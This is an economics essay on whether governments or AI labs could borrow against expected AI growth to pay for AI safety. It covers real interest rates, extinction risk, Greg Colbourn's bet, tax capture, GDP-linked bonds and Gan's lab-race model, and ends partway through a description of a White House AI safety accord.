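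The evidence linking growth to real interest rates is fairly good within the range of growth that rich countries have experienced. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields are close to real interest rates. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next ten years. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries also linked higher expected growth to higher real rates. But the ten-year periods overlap, which weakens the evidence. None of the four countries grew by anything like 10% a year, so the formula's predictions for an AI boom are an extrapolation.

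There is no comparable data for extinction. In their original forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish relied on evidence of what people do when their own life expectancy changes. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the idea that people invest less in their future when they expect to die sooner, but these people were responding to a treatment or a diagnosis, and few savers have information that definite about AI.

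### Investors aren't pricing in a boom

The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). It had risen from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026). Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in ten-year yields between late February and September came from real rates rather than higher expected inflation.

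These rates are high by recent standards but too low to reflect a confident forecast of explosive growth. With ρ = 1% and η = 1, a yield of 2.91% leaves 1.9 percentage points for growth and extinction risk together, and ordinary growth of 2% would account for all of that. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a March podcast interview, Halperin said the thirty-year real rate, at 2.75%, was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He thinks interest rates can show that investors are not confident of 30% growth soon, but can't easily show whether they expect 5%.

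A small chance of a boom is also hard to detect in interest rates. Suppose investors see a one-in-five chance of 10% annual growth for ten years, and otherwise expect 2%. With the same ρ and η, the ten-year rate would be about 4.2%, compared with 3% if they were sure of 2% growth. Many other things can move rates by a point.

One of them is borrowing by AI companies. Halperin mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest ever from a company with a good credit rating. Companies that borrow to build data centres push up interest rates even if savers have never thought about AI.

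### Yields fall when new models come out

If the theory is right, a surprisingly good AI model should raise long-term interest rates. But *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the dates of 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks.

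Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether the forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved earlier or later around each release. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. The result doesn't depend on any single release, although it is weaker over longer periods, when more unrelated news can interfere.

In the simplest model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption or think an extreme outcome, such as extinction, has become less likely. If the second explanation alone accounted for the fall in yields, each release would have to lower investors' estimate of the yearly chance of such an outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or almost 3 points over all 30 releases. It is hard to see why a better AI model would reassure them that much.

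Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations:

- The gains from AI may go to people who own shares, while the people who buy government bonds expect to lose income and save more.
- Wealthy people may save most of their gains, which increases the supply of loans.
- Faster growth may make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes this explanation.

The last explanation would most favor a government that wants to borrow, because lenders would charge it less interest when they expected a boom. But Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against a US default. That price should have fallen if investors thought US debt had become safer.

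In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) examine r*, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. By September 2025, their four estimates had risen by about 1 to 1.5 percentage points from their lows in 2020 and 2021. Across the three-day windows around 26 AI release dates, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. They warn that investors may learn about AI gradually, through rumours and company earnings calls, which a three-day window would miss.

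So far, AI news seems to have made government borrowing slightly cheaper. A fall of 0.3 percentage points in the interest rate would save about $4 billion on a $100 billion loan over ten years. But this is weak evidence of what lenders would charge once most of them expected 10% growth, because a single AI release changes their expectations far less than that.

Theory doesn't settle whether AI would raise or lower interest rates either. Caleb Maresca, an economist, has published one model in which AI raises rates to as much as 16% and another in which AI lowers them. Blockworks quotes him as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, argues from the productivity boom of the 1990s that real rates are too low if AI is about to cause another.

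### Faster growth may not lighten the debt

In the opening illustration, repaying $100 billion after ten years took only 0.19% of GDP if the economy grew by 10% a year. That required lenders to charge 4% in the middle of a boom. If they charge the Ramsey rate instead, the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate is

r − g = ρ + (η − 1) × g

When η = 1, the debt's growth rate exceeds the economy's by ρ, however fast the economy grows. Estimates that Chow and colleagues cite imply that η is usually between 0.5 and 5. The table repeats the illustration with ρ = 1%, no extinction risk and three values of η.

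| η | Interest rate with 2% growth | Repayment, share of GDP | Interest rate with 10% growth | Repayment, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.33% | 6% | 0.23% |
| 1 | 3% | 0.37% | 11% | 0.36% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.45% | 21% | 0.86% |

With η = 1, the boom makes almost no difference to the taxpayers' burden, because they are much richer but owe $284 billion instead of $134 billion. With η = 2, the boom nearly doubles the share of income that repayment takes. Growth noticeably reduces the burden only in the first row, where people don't mind much whether they consume now or later.

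A country can also face high interest rates without growing quickly itself. Silicon Continent's *r without g* warns that this could happen to Europe if AI speeds up growth elsewhere and raises interest rates around the world. In the illustration, a government that pays 11% interest while its economy grows by 2% needs 0.78% of GDP to repay the loan.

### Fixing the rate before lenders expect the boom

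A government can still gain by borrowing long-term at a fixed rate before lenders expect the growth. Suppose it borrows $100 billion for ten years at 3%, close to the real yield in December 2026, and growth then unexpectedly rises to 10% a year. At the end of the ten years it owes $134 billion, which is 0.17% of GDP by then. Chow and colleagues suggested the same kind of bet to philanthropists.

The government gains at the bondholders' expense. If the market rate jumps to 11% the day after the sale, a bond that pays $134 billion in ten years is worth only $47 billion. Many bondholders would be citizens of the same country, and some would be relying on the bonds for their pensions. The loss could also raise awkward questions if AI companies had been telling the government things the bondholders didn't know.

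The British government made a bargain of this kind in autumn 2021, though not because of AI, when it sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. At that rate, each £100 borrowed costs about £30 in real terms to repay fifty years later. The US government now has to pay almost 3%. That is still cheap if 10% growth is coming, but much of the opportunity that Chow and colleagues described has gone.

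Short loans don't work for this purpose. If the government borrows for one year at a time, lenders can raise the rate as soon as they see the boom coming. Lenders also charge more for a fixed-rate loan if they already see some chance of a boom. In the earlier example, where they put that chance at one in five, the government pays 4.2% and owes $151 billion. Repayment then takes 0.19% of GDP if the boom comes and 0.41% if it doesn't. If growth stays slow, taxpayers are slightly worse off than if nobody had ever suspected a boom.

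### Nobody collects after extinction

A debt that nobody has to repay after extinction may look like a bargain for the borrower. But lenders who agree about the risk will charge for it. Suppose they would accept 3% in a safe world and think there is a 2% chance of extinction each year. To receive the same amount on average, they need

1 + r = 1.03 / 0.98

which gives a rate of 5.1%. After ten years, the government owes $164 billion instead of $134 billion. The chance that anybody is alive to pay is 82%, so the average repayment is still $134 billion. The risk of extinction has only moved the cost onto the survivors.

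Lenders can't escape the risk of extinction by buying gold or shares instead, since those would be just as useless afterward. They can only lend less and spend more now. If people keep saving as usual, perhaps because they don't want to think about the danger, interest rates won't rise even if everybody agrees it is real.

The borrower gains if lenders see less risk than it does. Suppose the government puts the yearly risk at 5%, while lenders put it at zero and charge 3% interest. By the government's estimate, there is a 40% chance that it will never repay the $134 billion, so the average repayment is about $80 billion. If the lenders are right, the government has an ordinary loan.

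A government would find it hard to keep this advantage. To persuade voters that AI safety is worth $100 billion, it would have to explain publicly why it thinks the danger is so high. If it also convinced the lenders, they would want 8.4% interest, and the survivors would owe $224 billion. The rate would come down only if lenders believed that the safety programme would work.

### The Colbourn bet

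In 2024, Greg Colbourn took a small loan of this kind, which he and the lender called a bet. Colbourn thought there was roughly an even chance that AI would kill everyone by about the end of 2027. The lender, who put the yearly chance of human extinction at one in ten million, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he owes €20,000 plus inflation.

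That is a real interest rate of about 21% a year. Colbourn estimated that a 50% chance of paying €20,000 was worth the same as €10,000 now, and he thought the money would do far more good in 2024 than in 2027. The lender calculated that the bet would return more than the stock market if Colbourn paid at least 60% of what he owed, and expected him to pay about 90%.

Others on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Colbourn had made a bad deal. One suggested he could take out an ordinary loan of $10,000 and repay about $15,000 after four years. Colbourn replied that a bank had already refused him a mortgage because he had no stable income, although he owned property. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at around 10%, but the rate might rise. He also wanted the publicity, and a bank loan wouldn't have shown anyone how seriously he took the danger.

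Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000, but collateral was a problem for larger bets. He considered pledging his house, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. He could also have deposited the repayment with a third party, but someone who has €20,000 to deposit could give half of it to PauseAI immediately without a loan.

The lender also has to trust a borrower who expects the world to end. One commenter argued that such a borrower would have no good reason to keep any money for the repayment date, and could hardly accept the bet in good faith. Colbourn answered that using up shared resources for short-term gain had caused the AI problem. He was relying on his public reputation, which he said he valued more than the amounts at stake.

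Borrowing is easier for a national government because lenders count on future taxes and don't require a house as collateral. That is largely why it can borrow at 3% while Colbourn agreed to 21%. But a court can't make a government raise taxes either, so its lenders also depend on its reputation.

### Disasters that creditors survive

An AI disaster could ruin the economy without killing everyone. Surviving creditors would still want their money, perhaps more than ever. Chow and colleagues note that economists expect this kind of risk to lower real interest rates, because people save in case the disaster happens. This assumes that their savings would still be worth something afterwards.

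Suppose lenders want 3% in a safe world, and there is a 2% chance of a disaster in the coming year that would cut consumption in half. With η = 2, an extra dollar is then worth four times as much to the survivors. The interest rate on a one-year loan depends on how much of it the government repays after the disaster:

1 + r = 1.03 / (0.98 + 0.02 × 4 × share repaid)

| What a 2% yearly hazard would bring | Interest rate |
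|---|---|
| Extinction | 5.1% |
| Consumption halves, government repays nothing | 5.1% |
| Consumption halves, government repays a quarter | 3.0% |
| Consumption halves, government repays everything | −2.8% |

A government that lenders trusted completely could borrow at a negative rate, because its bonds would be a kind of insurance against disaster. If lenders expected it to default completely after a disaster, the same risk would add two percentage points to the rate, just as it would if the disaster left nobody alive to collect.

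Default would be a serious possibility. Christensen and Rudebusch expect US federal debt to soon exceed a year's GDP. If the economy shrank by half, the same debt would be more than two years' GDP, and the $100 billion safety loan would be a tiny part of it. Miller, Paron and Wachter (2025) argue in *Sovereign default and the decline in interest rates* that falling inflation and falling default risk explain much of the long decline in government bond yields. Their results for the years since Covid suggest that default risk may have returned, so a government probably can't count on borrowing at the negative rate in the table.

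### Would a debt that lapses make the borrower careless?

A government could avoid default by borrowing under a contract that cancels the debt after a defined AI disaster. Lenders would charge higher interest, but the survivors wouldn't have to repay the loan while rebuilding the country. As with any insurance, the borrower might take less care to prevent the disaster.

This worry is hard to take seriously in the case of extinction, because cancelling a $134 billion debt would save each American about $400, and nobody would accept a higher risk of death for that.

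If the debt lapsed after a smaller disaster, the government could save more than the value of the lives lost. At $10 million per life, $134 billion is equivalent to about 13,400 deaths. After a disaster that killed 1,000 people, the government would save $134 billion, while the loss of life would be valued at $10 billion. A government would be unlikely to welcome such a disaster, but it might be slower to pay for the last few precautions. It might also be too quick to blame AI for an accident with another cause. The contract could reduce both problems by cancelling the debt only after a much larger disaster, or by requiring the government to pay the money to the victims.

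When the government is the borrower, the clause also shouldn't make the developer less careful, because a developer that doesn't owe the debt gains nothing when it lapses. If the developer is the borrower, lenders could charge it more for poor safety practices, as AI Frontiers proposes for its catastrophe bonds.

The clause could help with safety by giving the lenders a reason to care about it. One forum commenter pointed out that Colbourn's bet gave the people on the other side a slightly stronger reason to want AI slowed down. The effect of €10,000 is tiny, but investors with $100 billion at stake could afford to hire their own inspectors.

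## Could the borrowing government collect enough of the later output?

In the simplest case, one country pays for the safety programme, gets the growth and repays the loan. If the United States borrowed $100 billion at 4%, it would owe $148 billion after ten years. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, projects that rapid AI growth would bring the federal government an extra $216 billion in 2030 alone, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*. That projection suggests the government could easily repay the loan.

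But the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030, about ten times the extra revenue. The safety loan would be one small claim among many on that revenue, but borrowing as much as Jones's main estimate implies, about 79% of GDP over five years, would be a very large one.

### Wages, profits and the tax on each

Suppose AI makes a $30 trillion economy 10% larger. If the government taxes the extra $3 trillion at 25%, it collects $750 billion a year, or 2.5% of the original GDP. At 15%, it collects $450 billion, or 1.5%.

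Both rates are realistic. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) tax extra income for the richest fifth of households at 25.9% if it comes from both work and capital, and at 15% if it comes only from capital. The 15% is a rough estimate. New investments that just cover their cost of funding face a tax rate of about 10%. Larger profits face the 21% corporate tax, and shareholders then pay an effective rate of only 9% on the rest, because they can put off capital gains tax for years or avoid it by leaving the shares to their heirs. The combined rate is 1 − 0.79 × 0.91, or 28%. Averaging 10% and 28% gives 19%, from which they subtract four percentage points for tax evasion.

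CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% thirty years later. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth, debt would end up 94 points below that projection when labour and capital share the gains, but only 49 points below it when capital gets all of them. Debt in the second case would be 126% of GDP, still well above the 2026 level.

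The Yale team found a similar effect over a much shorter period. In its rapid-growth scenario, the economy grows by 3.3% a year while income shifts from labour to capital. The government collects an extra $216 billion, but it would collect roughly twice that if labour's share of income stayed at its 2026 level, according to the summary in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026).

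Wenger (2026) points out in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* that the US is especially exposed because taxes on labour bring in about two thirds of federal revenue. AI could displace 10–15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, and highly paid workers such as lawyers and software developers would lose the most. The loss of revenue would depend on whether these workers find new jobs and whether companies can charge monopoly prices for AI.

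The technology think tank ITIF (2026) expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations and advises against redesigning the tax system around a fall in wages. A collapse in revenue seems unlikely. Suppose wages are 60% of income, and the government taxes wages at 25% and other income at 15%. If output grows by 10%, total revenue falls only if wages shrink by more than a quarter. But a government that borrows against expected AI growth needs revenue to rise substantially. Revenue could fall short of that even if every displaced worker finds a new job, because profits, which are taxed less in this example, can grow faster than wages.

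### How much of the boom would be left?

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) models the economy and the federal budget over ten years in four scenarios: an ordinary productivity boom, one that disrupts the labour market, one centred on health, and a combination of all three. A once-in-a-generation productivity boom could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%, but AI's side effects could cancel more than half of that improvement.

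Their summary also gives the cut as about five percentage points by 2036, although going from 6% to 2% is a cut of only four. The two figures probably have different starting points. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, describes the 6% as the current deficit. The five-point cut probably starts from the deficit that the model projects for 2036 without a boom, which would then be nearly 7%. The $2.2 trillion in Bove's title fits this too, since it is 5% of a $44 trillion economy, about the size of US GDP in 2036 if it grows from $30 trillion by 4% a year, including inflation.

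According to *Elon Musk says AI is the only way* (Pringle, 2026), the side effects cancel between half and two thirds of the improvement. That would leave a deficit of about 4.5% to 5.3% of GDP in 2036.

Harris and colleagues identify five side effects. Bove reports sizes for four, and the last column of the table gives a rough cost for each. The costs for retirees and displaced workers are based on an assumed $42,400 per person, the amount the US spends on a retiree each year according to Angelo (2026) in *AI could solve America’s $39 trillion debt crisis*.

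| Side effect | Reported size | Rough cost in one year |
|---|---|---|
| People live longer and collect benefits for more years | 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036 | $127 billion |
| People leave the workforce and need support | 6 million fewer workers in 2036 | Up to $254 billion |
| Interest rates rise, because companies invest heavily in chips and data centres | About $60 billion | $60 billion |
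| Countries compete to build AI weapons | Over $350 billion in ten years | $35 billion |

These costs add up to less than $480 billion, while half of the $2.2 trillion is $1.1 trillion. If the reported sizes all come from the same scenario, more than $600 billion of the loss must come from something else. The most likely source is lost tax revenue, from people who stop working and from the fifth side effect, the shift of income from wages to capital.

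Lenders care about this because they rely on budget surpluses before interest. Pringle reports that an ordinary boom would produce such a surplus. Interest already costs the US $88 billion a month, or about 3.5% of GDP a year, so a total deficit of 4.5% to 5.3% of GDP would probably leave little or no surplus before interest. The government could still repay the safety loan when it fell due, but it would borrow again to do so.

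### Would it help to abandon displaced workers?

Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* reports the Yale Budget Lab's May 2026 projections of what happens to the debt if AI puts many people out of work. The projections assume productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the last decade.

| Scenario | Federal debt in 2035, share of GDP |
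|---|---|
| No AI surge | 118% |
| AI surge with full employment | 100.3% |
| AI surge, workers leave the labour force and get $5,500 a year each | 108% |
| The same, with support of about $42,000 a year each | 112% |

The figures don't really support the claim in Angelo's article that AI can reverse the rise in debt only if the government stops supporting displaced workers. Raising support from $5,500 to $42,000 per person adds four points to the debt, so the first $5,500 should add only about 0.6 points. Most of the gap between 100.3% and 108% must therefore come from lost work, since people without jobs produce less and pay less tax. Helping them back into work could save much more than cutting off their support.

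### Would politicians leave the money alone?

Faster growth helps the budget mainly because spending doesn't keep up with it. In the mildest scenario Dynan and colleagues studied, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and debt is 39 percentage points of GDP lower after thirty years. Thirty of those points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices but not with wages. Only two points come from higher revenue as a share of GDP. The other seven come from existing debt, which shrinks relative to a larger economy even though interest rates are higher.

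Politicians may not let spending lag behind GDP for that long. Defence spending has shown no trend as a share of GDP for three decades, and revenue and most spending outside pensions and health care have shown none for six decades. Dynan and colleagues therefore think the improvement may be partly illusory.

In *Will AI pay off the West's debts?*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff makes a broader version of this argument. He considers whether rich countries could safely borrow against "ultra-rich future generations" and answers that "No one should bet the farm on it." He expects AI to raise capital's share of income, and capital is hard to tax because its owners have political power and can move it abroad. In a later Arab News column, *Will AI solve wealthy countries' debt woes?*, he adds that governments might simply spend any new revenue, and that AI will probably make deficits worse before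 it makes them better.

In one model run, higher productivity leaves the deficit larger after ten years, at 7.9% of GDP compared with 7.2%. The Washington Examiner article presenting the run attributes this to interest and health care costs. In that run, faster productivity growth raises the real interest rate by half a percentage point. On a debt about as large as GDP, that would eventually cost around 0.5% of GDP a year, several times the extra interest that Harris and colleagues expect. The result is an outlier, but it shows how much the deficit depends on interest rates when a government already owes so much.

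CBO added AI productivity gains to its main forecast for the first time in February 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. If the recent rise in productivity proves temporary, the US government could have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years. CBO's allowance for AI is only 0.1 percentage points a year, but a plan to repay a safety loan from AI growth could still count that growth twice.

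Rogoff warns about large and lasting deficits. A $148 billion repayment is less than two months of current US interest payments, so it wouldn't determine whether the country could pay its debts. His warning applies much more strongly to a safety programme that cost several percent of GDP every year.

### Taxing capital or AI companies

Before borrowing, a government could try to secure a larger share of AI growth. The most direct way is to tax capital more heavily. In the earlier illustration, raising the rate on the extra income from 15% to 25% would bring in another $300 billion a year. Dynan and colleagues mention raising the corporate tax and ending the rule that lets heirs avoid capital gains tax. Both would discourage some investment and drive some capital abroad. A consumption tax that exempts moderate spending would collect from capital owners when they spend their gains, including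 gains made before the tax began.

If the growth never comes, the government has little extra capital income to tax. It still owes the debt and has to raise other taxes or cut spending, so ordinary taxpayers bear the risk.

A levy on AI companies would charge the industry that creates the danger. It could apply to computing power, data or the use of AI. A levy set in law would also give lenders more assurance than a voluntary pledge by AI companies to share exceptional profits. But it is hard to define an AI company or work out how much of a bank's profit comes from AI. If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the gains may go to the businesses that use it, and a levy on developers' profits would miss them.

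The levy would also raise the least money when the government most needed it. If AI disappointed, AI companies would shrink and ordinary taxpayers would have to repay the loan out of an economy that hadn't grown much.

### Buying shares in AI companies

A government that owned shares in companies would gain directly from rising profits. Dynan and colleagues note that companies have many ways to reduce taxable profits but few reasons to reduce what they pay their owners. Giving up a public stake may also be politically harder than cutting a tax.

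Borrowing to buy the shares increases the risk to taxpayers, and Dynan and colleagues call it a leveraged bet. Suppose the government borrows $200 billion at 3% for ten years and spends half on AI safety and half on shares. At the end it owes $269 billion, and the shares have to return 10.4% a year to cover the whole debt. If they return 7%, they are worth $197 billion, which repays the money borrowed to buy them and almost half of the safety loan. If they lose half their value, taxpayers have to cover $219 billion, compared with $134 billion if the government had borrowed only for safety.

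A government could instead require AI companies to pay a one-off tax in shares, a proposal that Dynan and colleagues also discuss. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of each company. If the growth never came, the shares would be nearly worthless, but the government would not have borrowed to buy them. Taxpayers would still have to repay the safety loan.

Much of the gain may also come before a company sells shares to the public. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that private firms hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Buying into private firms early is riskier and harder to manage. A government that owns AI shares also has a conflict of interest, because it loses money when its safety rules slow the industry.

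### Bonds that pay more when the economy grows

With the first three methods, taxpayers still owe the whole safety loan if growth never comes. A GDP-linked bond shifts part of that risk to the lenders, because its payments rise and fall with GDP. In this illustration, the government borrows $100 billion for ten years in a $30 trillion economy. The ordinary bond pays 3% interest, and the GDP-linked bond pays the same amount if growth is 2% a year.

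| Growth per year | Ordinary bond | Share of GDP | GDP-linked bond | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $134 billion | 0.45% | $110 billion | 0.37% |
| 2% | $134 billion | 0.37% | $134 billion | 0.37% |
| 10% | $134 billion | 0.17% | $286 billion | 0.37% |

If the economy stagnates, lenders get $24 billion less from the GDP-linked bond than from the ordinary bond. In a boom, they get more than twice as much, and taxpayers give up the same share of income as they would have without the boom. The government loses the chance to gain at the lenders' expense, but it also doesn't have to borrow before they notice that a boom is coming.

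A boom might not change what lenders will pay for the bond. If interest rates rise to 11%, the Ramsey rate when η = 1, then $286 billion in ten years is worth about $100 billion today, so the larger payment makes up for the higher rate.

Lenders might still want a higher return on a GDP-linked bond because it pays least when the economy is weak and they need money most. They would also have to trust the borrower's statisticians to measure GDP fairly.

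If most of the growth goes to lightly taxed capital, payments on a GDP-linked bond rise faster than the government's revenue. Linking the payments to tax revenue would avoid this, but then the government could lower them by cutting taxes, so lenders would probably insist on a minimum payment.

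## What breaks if a different developer gains?

Suppose a safety measure costs 10 now and later brings 30 to whichever AI lab is in the lead. A lender will put up the 10 if it can expect 12 back. The measure is worth taking because 30 is more than 12. If everyone knows which lab will lead, that lab can borrow the 10, repay 12 out of its gain and keep 18.

Now suppose three labs are equally likely to lead, and a lab that falls behind can't repay anything. A lender to one of them has only a one-in-three chance of being repaid, so the lab would have to promise 36, which is more than the whole gain. The loan fails, even though the measure is worth just as much as before.

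A lab with plenty of other income could promise to repay 12 whether or not it took the lead. It still wouldn't want the loan, because a one-in-three chance of gaining 30 is worth only 10. Borrowing alone makes sense only for a lab with at least a 40% chance of leading (12/30). If there were two equal labs instead of three, each would have a 50% chance, so either could borrow alone.

A lab can also lose part of the gain to its customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models an AI company that sells access to its model to several competing businesses. A safer AI model saves those businesses money. Bargaining over fees gives the AI company only part of that saving, so it may spend too little on safety. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, and leaves out catastrophes, but the same arithmetic applies to the example. If bargaining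 left a lab with less than 40% of the 30, it would turn the measure down even if it were sure to lead.

The loan works again if all three labs sign a contract under which the leader repays the 12. The lender gets its money whichever lab leads, the leader keeps 18, and the other two owe nothing. Before anyone knows who will lead, each lab can expect to gain 6.

This assumes that one safety measure is enough for all three labs, such as research they can all use. If each lab had to spend its own 10, together they would owe 36 for a gain of 30.

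### What the contract needs

A court has to be able to tell which lab leads and whether the gain has arrived. A lab could claim that a rival was ahead, or move its profits to another company. The hardest argument would be about how much of the profit came from the safety measure. The labs could avoid that argument by agreeing that the leader pays 12 regardless, and that the leader is decided by a simple test, such as the highest revenue from AI in a given year. The leader would then have to pay even if the measure had been useless, so all three labs would want a say in choosing the measure.

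The leader also has to be able to repay. If there is a 10% chance that it can't, the repayment it must promise rises from 12 to 13.3. Nobody could repay after a catastrophe, so at the 75% risk in Gan's main scenario, the leader would have to promise 48. If lenders believed that safety work would lower the risk to 51%, as in Gan's compute-allocation model, the leader would have to promise about 24.5, and the loan would work.

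New labs are a problem because they haven't signed the agreement. If a fourth lab appears and all four are equally likely to lead, a signatory leads in 75% of cases, so the signatory that leads has to repay 16. That lab can still afford this, but existing labs may notice that outsiders do better. The table shows what happens with three labs when only some of them sign.

| Labs that sign | Repayment if a signatory leads | Expected gain of each signatory | Expected gain of each outsider |
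|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36 (the loan fails) | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 18 | 4 | 10 |
| Three | 12 | 6 | – |

If two labs have already signed, the third expects 10 if it stays out and 6 if it joins, so each lab would like to be the one that stays out. The labs could solve this by agreeing that the contract takes effect only if all three sign, since refusing would then leave every lab with nothing. That doesn't work for a lab that appears five years later, so covering new entrants would probably require a law.

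### Why labs race

In the example, luck determines which lab leads. Real labs can improve their chances of leading by going faster, which increases the danger for everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this race among three labs.

Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Safety always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. At the end, every lab has a business, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as that business. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. If any lab causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything.

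Consider a lab that is deciding whether to take one more month. Waiting for its payoff costs it 0.25% of its value, and the worse odds of winning the prize cost it another 2.5%. The lab accepts the delay only if this raises its chance of survival by about 2.75%. But its own research causes only a third of the danger. It therefore keeps racing unless a month's delay by all three labs would raise the chance of survival by three times as much, about 8.3%. Gan's formula for this hurdle is

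hurdle for a racing lab = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), π is the prize's share of the industry's final value (half), and κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds (0.075 per month).

Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, everyone slows down together, so nobody's odds get worse, and the rule accounts for all the danger. Another month is then worth taking if it raises the chance of survival by just 0.25%.

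| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

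The 18 months is an input rather than a prediction. It is the same input as in Gan's compute-allocation model, where Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that speed. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on the generous assumption that a lab's computing power keeps doubling every six months. A lab that uses 0.06% of its computing power for capability research has almost stopped, and it finishes only because of this doubling. Over 69 months, its computing power would grow nearly 3,000-fold, which is hard to imagine for a company whose products barely improve. The version with at most 12 months of delay is more realistic, and it still lowers the risk by 28 percentage points.

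It is also hard to say how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize. If Gan removes the contest first, that closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. Neither figure is the right one, because the two problems multiply each other. When the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the figures fall to 69% and 20%.

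### When one lab slows down alone

If one lab adopts the 0.06% share alone, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule would achieve. By a rough calculation from Gan's formulas, the risk would be 61% if the rivals didn't slow at all, so most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab's own research.

The same formulas show who gains. The values below are also rough calculations that Gan doesn't report. They assume each lab's own business is worth 100 and the prize 300, and allow for discounting and the chance of catastrophe.

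| | Value of the restrained lab | Value of each rival | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 48 | 48 | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 38 | 101 | 57% |
| Common rule | 159 | 159 | 6% |

The restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1%. It loses 10 overall, even though it is more likely to survive. Each rival gains 53, partly from the lower risk and partly from having one fewer competitor. The gains go to the rivals, and the restrained lab has none from which to repay a lender.

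The lab's rivals could cover the loss of 10 many times over. But once the lab has slowed down, they have no reason to pay, so they would have to commit beforehand, as in the three-lab contract.

All three labs do much better under the common rule, but a promise to follow it wouldn't hold without enforcement. If two labs kept to 0.06% and the third secretly used 5%, the third lab would be worth about 270 instead of 159.

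### A loan leaves the reward for speed in place

Gan doesn't model loans, but the formulas suggest that sharing the cost of safety wouldn't slow the race. If the three labs sign the contract from the beginning of this section, the leader gains an extra 30 and repays 12. Coming first is then worth 318 instead of 300, which gives the labs slightly more reason to hurry.

Even if the measure added nothing to the leader's profit, repaying 12 would only shrink the prize to 288, and the hurdle for one more month of delay would fall from about 8.3% to 8.1%. The contract can still be worth signing because it pays for safety work that wouldn't otherwise happen.

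A government could use borrowed money to pay each lab for every month it waited. This would change the labs' incentives, but it would be expensive. At the pace of the common rule, a lab that finishes a month earlier gains about 2.7% of its value. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and 2.7% of that is about $37 billion. A $100 billion loan would pay for less than three such months at one lab. The first months of delay would cost much less, because they remove the most danger, which also benefits the lab.

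### What the White House Accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it together with executives from six companies: Nvidia, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it asks each company for four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
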